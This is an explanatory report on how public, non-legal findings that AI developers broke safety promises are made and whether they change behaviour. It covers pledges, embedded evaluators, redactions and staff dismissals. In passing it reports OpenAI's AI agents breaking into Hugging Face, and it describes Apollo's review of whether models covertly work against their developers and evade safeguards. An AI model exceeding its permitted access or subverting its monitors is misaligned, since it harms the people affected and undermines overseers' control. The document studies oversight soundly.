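# Non-legal findings that an AI developer breached a safety practice, and whether they change behaviour

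## What a non-legal finding of breach is

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that the "immediate lesson" was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts to inform governments, and they cannot fine OpenAI or order it to do anything. What effect can such a statement have on how an AI developer works?

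Non-legal findings of breach are older than AI. Governments have long appointed expert commissions after nuclear accidents and oil spills, and trade associations in medicines and chemicals run codes of conduct under which members answer to one another. In these cases, somebody concludes in public that a firm broke a safety practice, and any consequences come about, at least at first, without a court or regulator. AI developers began to make public safety promises in any number only in 2023, mostly with no law behind them, and outsiders soon began to publish judgements on whether the companies had kept those promises.

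A finding of breach is a published, reasoned conclusion that a named firm did not follow a stated safety practice. It is non-legal if by itself it carries no fine, order or liability. Such a finding needs a practice that the firm accepted, a body whose judgement other people trust, and a conclusion that those people can read. A firm can accept a practice by signing a pledge, joining an association that has a code, or publishing its own policy. If it has not accepted the practice, the conclusion is only criticism, and the firm can answer that it never agreed to the standard. The firm need not trust the body, as long as its customers, investors, staff or regulators do. The conclusion must be published because a confidential report may influence the managers who read it but gives nobody else a reason to act. It must also include the reasoning, so that readers can tell a careful conclusion from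 an opinion.

Some bodies go further and issue a censure, a formal public statement of disapproval by a body with recognised standing. A body may also find a breach without censuring anyone, for instance where the firm reported its own lapse and corrected it. The UN panel's statement is doubtful even as a finding, since the panel named no promise that OpenAI had broken. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) also objected, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, that the statement treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of the company.

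### Who makes findings

After a disaster, a government or an international body may convene a one-off expert inquiry to establish what happened. The inquiry attracts attention, and its members often see documents that no outsider had seen before. It then dissolves, and unless someone has arranged for follow-up, no one has the job of checking whether the firm acted on the findings.

An industry or profession sets up a standing complaints tribunal under a written code, before any particular complaint arises, and the tribunal rules on case after case. Press councils and the panels that judge drug advertising are examples. The members hear the firm's side. Over the years their decisions build up precedent, so a firm can often predict the next ruling.

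An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models or safety practices. One example is METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and the UN panel drew on its work for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief behind the September statement. Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything important. An embedded evaluator depends on that permission even more, because they work on the developer's premises and see far more, with access close to an employee's.

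Advocacy watchdogs are campaigning groups that track what firms do and publicise their lapses. In February 2025, one such group, The Midas Project (2025), announced that most of the 16 companies that made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of those promises.

An allegation like this is weaker than a tribunal's ruling, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether it is true. The group picks the firm, collects the evidence and decides the case, and no rule requires it to hear the firm's response. It works mostly from public material, its readers already know its leanings, and the firm never accepted it as a judge. The firm can therefore dismiss the allegation easily, whereas a firm that rejects a tribunal's ruling has to explain why it signed up to the tribunal. The difference is smaller when anyone can check the allegation, and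 how often they can depends on how the promise is worded.

### What AI developers have promised

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a firm makes without a law requiring it. The White House obtained the first major set from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. The companies agreed to have internal and external testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on societal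 risks and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

A company can plainly break some of these commitments, such as the one to publish a safety report with each major new model. It would be hard to show that a company had failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's own best existing model, so a smaller and cheaper model released six months later falls outside them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

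The second large set came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before a further summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Several developers already had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts four companies that later joined the original 16.

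A framework under the Seoul text must set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it, and explain how the developer will stay below them. A developer that cannot stay below them undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also describes thresholds as being "breached", which can be confusing, because a developer does not break a promise just because its model crosses a threshold. A finding of breach means only that the developer broke its promise by then deploying the model without the safeguards it had said it would apply.

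Two clauses in the policy archive AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) make the promises looser than the headline suggests. The signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they announce the change and give reasons. The signatories also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by disclosing that it allows no outside assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel, welcomed the commitments in the British government's release and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, is one such measure. It also makes escalation possible, which means passing an unresolved finding to a body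 that can impose a sanction.

A reader who has the text can partly test the Midas Project's allegation. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as the list stood in March 2025, shows published frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six, including Mistral AI, had published nothing a month after the deadline, and readers can check that without trusting a campaigning group. The allegation is harder to test for Meta and xAI. Both are on METR's list, xAI with a draft, so the charge against them depends on whether what they published included everything they had promised. That is a question of interpretation, so the standing of whoever answers it matters a good deal.

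### How far companies had kept the White House promises by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for documents in which the company showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute the disagreements largely to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in what the companies had published.

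The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off of 31 December 2024, came lowest with 13.3%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%; its individual scores fit the lower one.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but that figure overstates their performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points by default.

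The average measures documented fulfilment at the end of 2024. It is not evidence that companies broke nearly half of their promises, and the study is not a finding of breach against any of the 16. A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence of fulfilment. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had made public, and the companies had promised to publish in just one of the eight commitments. A company that guards its model weights well may, for that reason, publish little about how it does so. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

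Under a scoring scheme like this one, a company loses points for staying silent, but a developer that stays silent about an incident may avoid a finding. Fortune (2026) noted in July 2026 that the public knew of the Hugging Face break-in only because both companies had chosen to disclose it, and that no policy then in force for managing the risks of frontier models would have required them to tell even a government. The findings on record are therefore a skewed sample of the breaches that occur, and probably overrepresent the firms that disclose more.

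### What can change after a finding

Suppose a company has promised to publish a safety report with every major model, and an independent evaluator finds that it released one without a report. The company may then publish the missing report. That repairs the breach, and an outsider can easily confirm it, but the company may well release another major model without a report.

A lasting change of practice would mean that the company publishes a report the day it releases each later model, perhaps because it now holds back a release until the report is ready. Nobody can establish this in the first few months, because it takes several releases, ideally including one that the company was in a hurry to make.

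A finding may also change behaviour at other firms. A rival might read it, check its own recent releases and fill a gap. Across an industry, such changes could well outweigh any at the firm named in the finding, and they are easy to miss because companies seldom announce that a finding against a competitor prompted them to check.

The company may instead rewrite the promise, so that its policy now requires a report "within a reasonable time". This is a change in behaviour, and it puts the company back in full compliance. A tally of breaches would show an improvement, though the reports come as late as before. Some revisions are reasonable, since promises can be badly drafted and the Seoul signatories openly reserved the right to revise theirs. Judging a particular case requires comparing the old and new texts to see what the company may now do that it could not do before. An edit to the clause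 the finding concerned, made a few weeks after the finding, deserves more suspicion than a general overhaul that was already scheduled. A company may also combine responses, for example by publishing the overdue report in the same week that it softens the clause.

### Whether the finding caused the change

Even a clear and lasting change in a company's behaviour may not have been caused by the finding. The incident, the press coverage and the finding tend to come close together, and each gives the company a reason to act.

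The events of summer 2026 show how hard it can be to identify what changed a developer's behaviour. By 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), other AI executives were demanding details of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had said it was conducting a review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (UVA Darden, 2026) recounts that two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in support of it. Two others introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. That bill includes independent audits and incident reporting, but it built on a discussion draft from June, before the disclosure. The UN panel published its statement two months later, so the statement cannot explain what OpenAI had already decided by the end of July. If OpenAI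 changes something in October, the break-in, the coverage, the bills or the panel's statement could be the cause.

Timing alone doesn't establish whether a finding changed a firm's behaviour. A firm that expects an unfavourable report has reason to act before it appears, so a change that precedes the finding may still be partly its effect. A change that follows the finding may have happened anyway, because inquiries begin when things have gone unusually badly, and some improvement is then likely even if nobody publishes a finding.

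A finding is a plausible cause of a change if it made a specific criticism that nobody had made before and the firm then changed exactly what was criticised. It is a much less plausible cause if newspapers had already been widely calling for the same change. Where possible, it also helps to compare the firm with one that had a similar incident but no finding against it. Internal documents and former employees can show what managers were worried about at the time, though a company has its own reasons for publicly crediting one influence over another.

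The same difficulty applies to promises in general. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored reported their models' capabilities, as they had promised, but the researchers note that market forces reward this anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have improved their conduct, or the association may simply have attracted the largest developers, both as founders and as later members, and these have the most staff to write such documents and receive the most public attention. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a company did anything it would not have done without the promise.

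## How findings are made and what makes them credible

A body investigating a possible breach has to choose a standard, obtain evidence, hear the developer's reply, reach a decision, and publish it. The developer can influence every step because it holds most of the evidence and usually decides which outsiders may see it. How much readers should trust a finding of a breach, or an evaluator's report that it found none, depends largely on how much of the process the developer controlled.

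In September 2026 the heads of two developers promised to give up some of that control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The White House Accord that AI executives signed later that month also included independent evaluation, but it did not specify how evaluators should work.

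Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In the table below, the Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The OpenAI terms come mainly from the company's announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote that announcement.

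| Developer | Evaluator | What it will examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | METR, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic, which must approve the text |
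| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with narrower rights than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Apollo, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
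| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks many times and the developer's software rewards the better attempts.)

### Choosing the standard

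A developer that chooses the standard for its own audit can choose one it already meets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should set their own criteria instead of checking the ones the company prefers, and should judge a developer against its own published policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

The scope of the inquiry matters as much as the standard. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a correct result about one part of a company as a verdict on the whole. A developer runs many models at once, some only internally, so an auditor may find the public product well controlled and never see a riskier internal model. Or the auditor may test the public product's defences and miss that the company stores its model weights carelessly. In either case, the report could be entirely accurate and still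 mislead readers about the company.

OpenAI settled much of the scope in advance. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. METR may choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

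A small team can properly answer a narrow question, and the largest training run is a sensible place to look for serious failures. OpenAI also describes its earlier pre-release tests as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. But evaluators who choose their own methods may still have no say in which question the test addresses.

None of Apollo's four claims is a promise. If Apollo finds that training did encourage subversion, it will have shown that OpenAI was wrong, but somebody would still have to identify a commitment that OpenAI broke. METR is better placed to find a breach at Anthropic, because it may publish on the company's practices and incidents. It could therefore compare what Anthropic does with the promises in its safety framework.

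### Obtaining evidence

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read the answers, as a customer does. They examined models far more than how companies make safety decisions, and they usually did so once, although developers change their systems constantly. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes did not disclose who they were. Older industries have gone further. Aviation requires designs to be approved before use and incidents to be reported, and financial auditors read highly sensitive records under established rules on conflicts of interest. But Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself.

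They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can support:

- At level 1, auditors spend between a few weeks and a few months on one system. They mostly query it from outside and take the company's word for a good deal, including how it trained the model.
- At level 2, they spend months at least, read internal safety documents and samples of training logs, interview staff in several departments, and rerun some of the company's own tests.
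- At level 3, the lead auditor stays for years, sees the inner workings of every model and may examine any area of concern.
- At level 4, auditors verify the company's conduct continuously and could detect an active attempt to deceive them.

Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at the two lower levels may catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. This seriously limits findings of breach, because a firm that knows it has broken a promise has a reason to hide the evidence. A clean report at these levels is therefore weak evidence of good conduct, while a critical report is stronger evidence of misconduct because the auditor reached it despite the firm's control over what they saw.

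The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit if companies commissioned more audits. The paper also counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. This is a favourable judgement on one contributor's employer, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper's account of what current assessments lack deserves more trust because it criticises these contributors' own field.

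In an early review for Anthropic, METR received all its non-public evidence through the company, as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Evidence provided this way can be incomplete, as it was at first in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, Reuters reported. They obtained a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even with the extra days, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones.

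Embedding is meant to solve this problem by giving evaluators time to notice what is missing. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), citing the company's post, reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks at its offices and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, communications with its lawyers and details of model architecture. It fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that it nevertheless generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

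Six people may still be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the flow of documents. He based this prediction on his experience of security audits, and the METR team had only just started when he made it.

OpenAI is sharing some of the same kinds of material, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Apollo will have a team of six for four months. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find it difficult to tell whether OpenAI is keeping to that agreement, because a training log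 can be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants more access than this. In Apollo's view, a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has to all relevant data, logs and documents, even where the developer is trying to hide something.

METR's access at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it. Apollo's pilot is as long as a level 2 audit and includes some of the internal evidence, but its question is narrower and OpenAI decides whom Apollo may interview.

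These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, and points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may yet deliver what Altman promised, but it had not done so by the end of November.

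### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators can only request documents they suspect exist, and employees are often the people who can tell them. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for the withheld categories. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk to employees the company has approved and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. These terms therefore give employees no private way to report a problem to Apollo.

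Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs, provided they fall within the agreed period, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

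Some rule like this is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken or bear grudges, and a careful investigator would look for corroboration anyway. The weakness is that the company under assessment supplies the corroboration. Asking for an attestation may also reveal roughly what an employee said, and managers of a small team could probably guess who said it.

That risk is real if employees believe they can lose their jobs for talking to evaluators. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

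Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which he denied it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three also published a letter saying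 Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, it wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

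OpenAI did not publish the details of its investigation, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The dismissals could discourage staff from helping evaluators, though they do not prove that OpenAI retaliates against those who do. OpenAI's remark to NPR implies that some of the conduct involved an outside evaluator, but its public statements do not explain what made contact proper or improper. A cautious employee who read both accounts would probably say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The three dismissed employees, who were not neutral witnesses, wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid.

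Evaluators had anticipated the problem. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo do not provide for such interviews.

### Hearing the firm's reply

A fair procedure lets the company respond before anyone reaches a decision, because outsiders can misread logs or miss a safeguard that the company knows about. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. This is difficult because a company's comments on a draft usually mix corrections with requests for more favourable wording.

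METR and Redwood were unusually open about how they handled OpenAI's review of their Hugging Face report. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Most people who hear about a long technical report get its emphasis and tone from the summary or the press, so such edits can change what the public learns even when every fact is kept. Given the disclosure, readers can expect some softening, but they cannot judge how much without the earlier draft.

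A firm can also reply in public after the report appears, without changing the evaluator's text. When METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a public post that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply, and readers can compare it with the report.

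Companies may use the period before publication to fix what the evaluator found. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier audits to allow this, and it clearly improves safety. But the report should still record the lapse, because if it describes only the repaired practice, readers will not learn that the company had broken its promise.

### Deciding

A company can usually influence an evaluator's conclusions without dictating them, through whom it selects, what it pays and whether it invites them back. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in vetting people who will see its secrets, but a company that approves team members could also keep out the researchers it expects to be toughest.

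Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's description of Anthropic's terms and Mother Jones's description of OpenAI's do not mention fees, so their readers cannot judge how much money is at stake for any of the evaluators.

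Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire will use its platform to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may well build safer models with Goodfire's help, but a firm doing that work is poorly placed to judge whether its client kept a promise.

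An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood's admission about their drafting is the best evidence for her point, because it came from the evaluators themselves.

The UN panel needs no developer's permission to exist, and it has both expertise and a public mandate. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that it had not established its independence. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It did not give the amounts or conditions, or publish declarations of its members' interests. Member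 states appointed the experts from a list that the Secretary-General drew up, and it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's output. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

They also criticised how the panel reached its conclusions. The panel presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", so readers could not see where the experts disagreed or how they had resolved those disagreements. Although the panel warned that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems, it relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

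Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not an obvious opponent of it. The remedies the group proposes include a published method for reaching conclusions, visible disagreement, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular report. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database.

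The criticism gives readers less reason to rely on the panel's statement, because they cannot check who had an interest in the conclusion or whether any member dissented. It does not show that the panel was wrong about OpenAI, since it concerned the panel's preliminary report and came before the Hugging Face break-in. The panel also drew on METR's investigation, and its members could not add evidence that OpenAI had never shown to METR. Their expertise helped them interpret METR's findings, but the evidence came from a process that OpenAI had partly controlled.

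### Publishing

The September pledges were firmest on publication, and the companies soon tried to qualify them. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

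Anthropic's terms of 15 October divide evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, also gets access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

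Amodei's pledge therefore holds for METR, apart from the redactions, but not for SecureBio. Anthropic says that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship, and that it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. For now, readers of a favourable SecureBio report cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

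OpenAI's evaluators can publish after the company has redacted confidential information. Apollo will write two reports and draw its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI told Reuters that its evaluators in general can disclose whether it made major redactions.

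This right to disclose a removal is an important part of both sets of terms, because without it readers would take the remaining text for the whole. When evaluators can mention cuts, each cut makes readers somewhat more suspicious of the company, which gives it a reason to make few. Readers still have to take the conclusion on trust. For example, Apollo could report that OpenAI's safeguards would miss a certain kind of subversion but have to leave out every test that shows it, and OpenAI could then call the conclusion unsupported.

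The companies have a real case for holding things back. Evaluators who work inside one developer could carry its methods to a rival, and the parties to the October talks discussed barring them from working at two developers at once. Some details would help people who want to misuse a model. McCandlish made a less familiar argument about METR's November report, from which Anthropic had removed the specific causes of its faster progress. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give other developers a roadmap for speeding up, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. The argument is plausible, but it would serve just as well for a company that only wanted to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. (Anthropic had arranged this study separately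 from the embedded team, so the October terms did not govern it.)

One partial answer is to let the evaluator read everything and comment on the cuts. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in its public review. But a company can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so that there is no redaction to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of another Anthropic risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the company had only summarised. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then check whether a cut protected a secret or concealed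 a failing.

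## How a ruling can work without a penalty

A developer can usually ignore a non-legal finding without paying a fine. Governments are in much the same position when an international tribunal rules against them, yet they often comply. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal ruled that Britain owed the United States $15.5 million for the damage that the *Alabama*, a British-built Confederate warship, had done during the Civil War. Britain paid, although the tribunal had no way to collect the money.

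The legal scholars Richard McAdams and Tom Ginsburg, in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), used game theory to explain why a ruling can work without a penalty. In their "expressive" theory, a ruling works through what people learn from it and come to expect of each other, even if the losing side neither fears punishment nor respects the tribunal. McAdams returned to the subject in a 2015 book, *The Expressive Powers of Law*. Rasmusen (2015) reviewed the book in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*. He wrote that nobody thinks penalties explain all obedience to law, and he doubted that they are even the typical reason for it.

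### Facts and focal points

Ginsburg and McAdams start from disputes in which each side wants to win but wants even more to avoid a fight. For example, two states may claim a strip of land that neither thinks is worth a war. They can avoid fighting if they share a convention, such as leaving land to whoever possessed it first. The convention fails when they apply it differently, because they disagree about what counts as possession or about who arrived first. Each then expects the other to withdraw, and neither does.

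A ruling can resolve either disagreement. If the states disagree about the facts, the judges can investigate and publish what they find, and a government that trusts their competence will revise its beliefs. If the convention is ambiguous, there may be no fact to discover, but the judges can still publicly pick one reading. This can make it a focal point, an outcome people expect each other to settle on because something public has singled it out.

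The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of focal points in 1960. He asked residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling also imagined a bystander, with no authority and no power to punish anyone, directing traffic at a junction where the lights had failed. If the bystander signals one driver to stop and another to go, the first driver can see that the other has a signal to go, and will probably stop to avoid a collision.

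Ginsburg and McAdams reviewed the International Court of Justice's cases and concluded that the record strongly supports the theory. States complied most in disputes where both sides needed to coordinate. This pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the rulings caused compliance, because governments that take a border dispute to court may already be more willing to compromise than most.

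### A worked example

Suppose a bank buys an AI model under a contract that obliges the developer to follow its own safety framework. The framework requires extra monitoring for high-risk models. The bank thinks this requirement covers the model it bought, and the developer disagrees. Each side can insist on its reading or yield. If both insist, the deal collapses and each gets 0. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they agree on partial monitoring and get 2 each. In the table, the developer's payoff comes first.

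| | Bank insists | Bank yields |
|---|---|---|
| Developer insists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Developer yields | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

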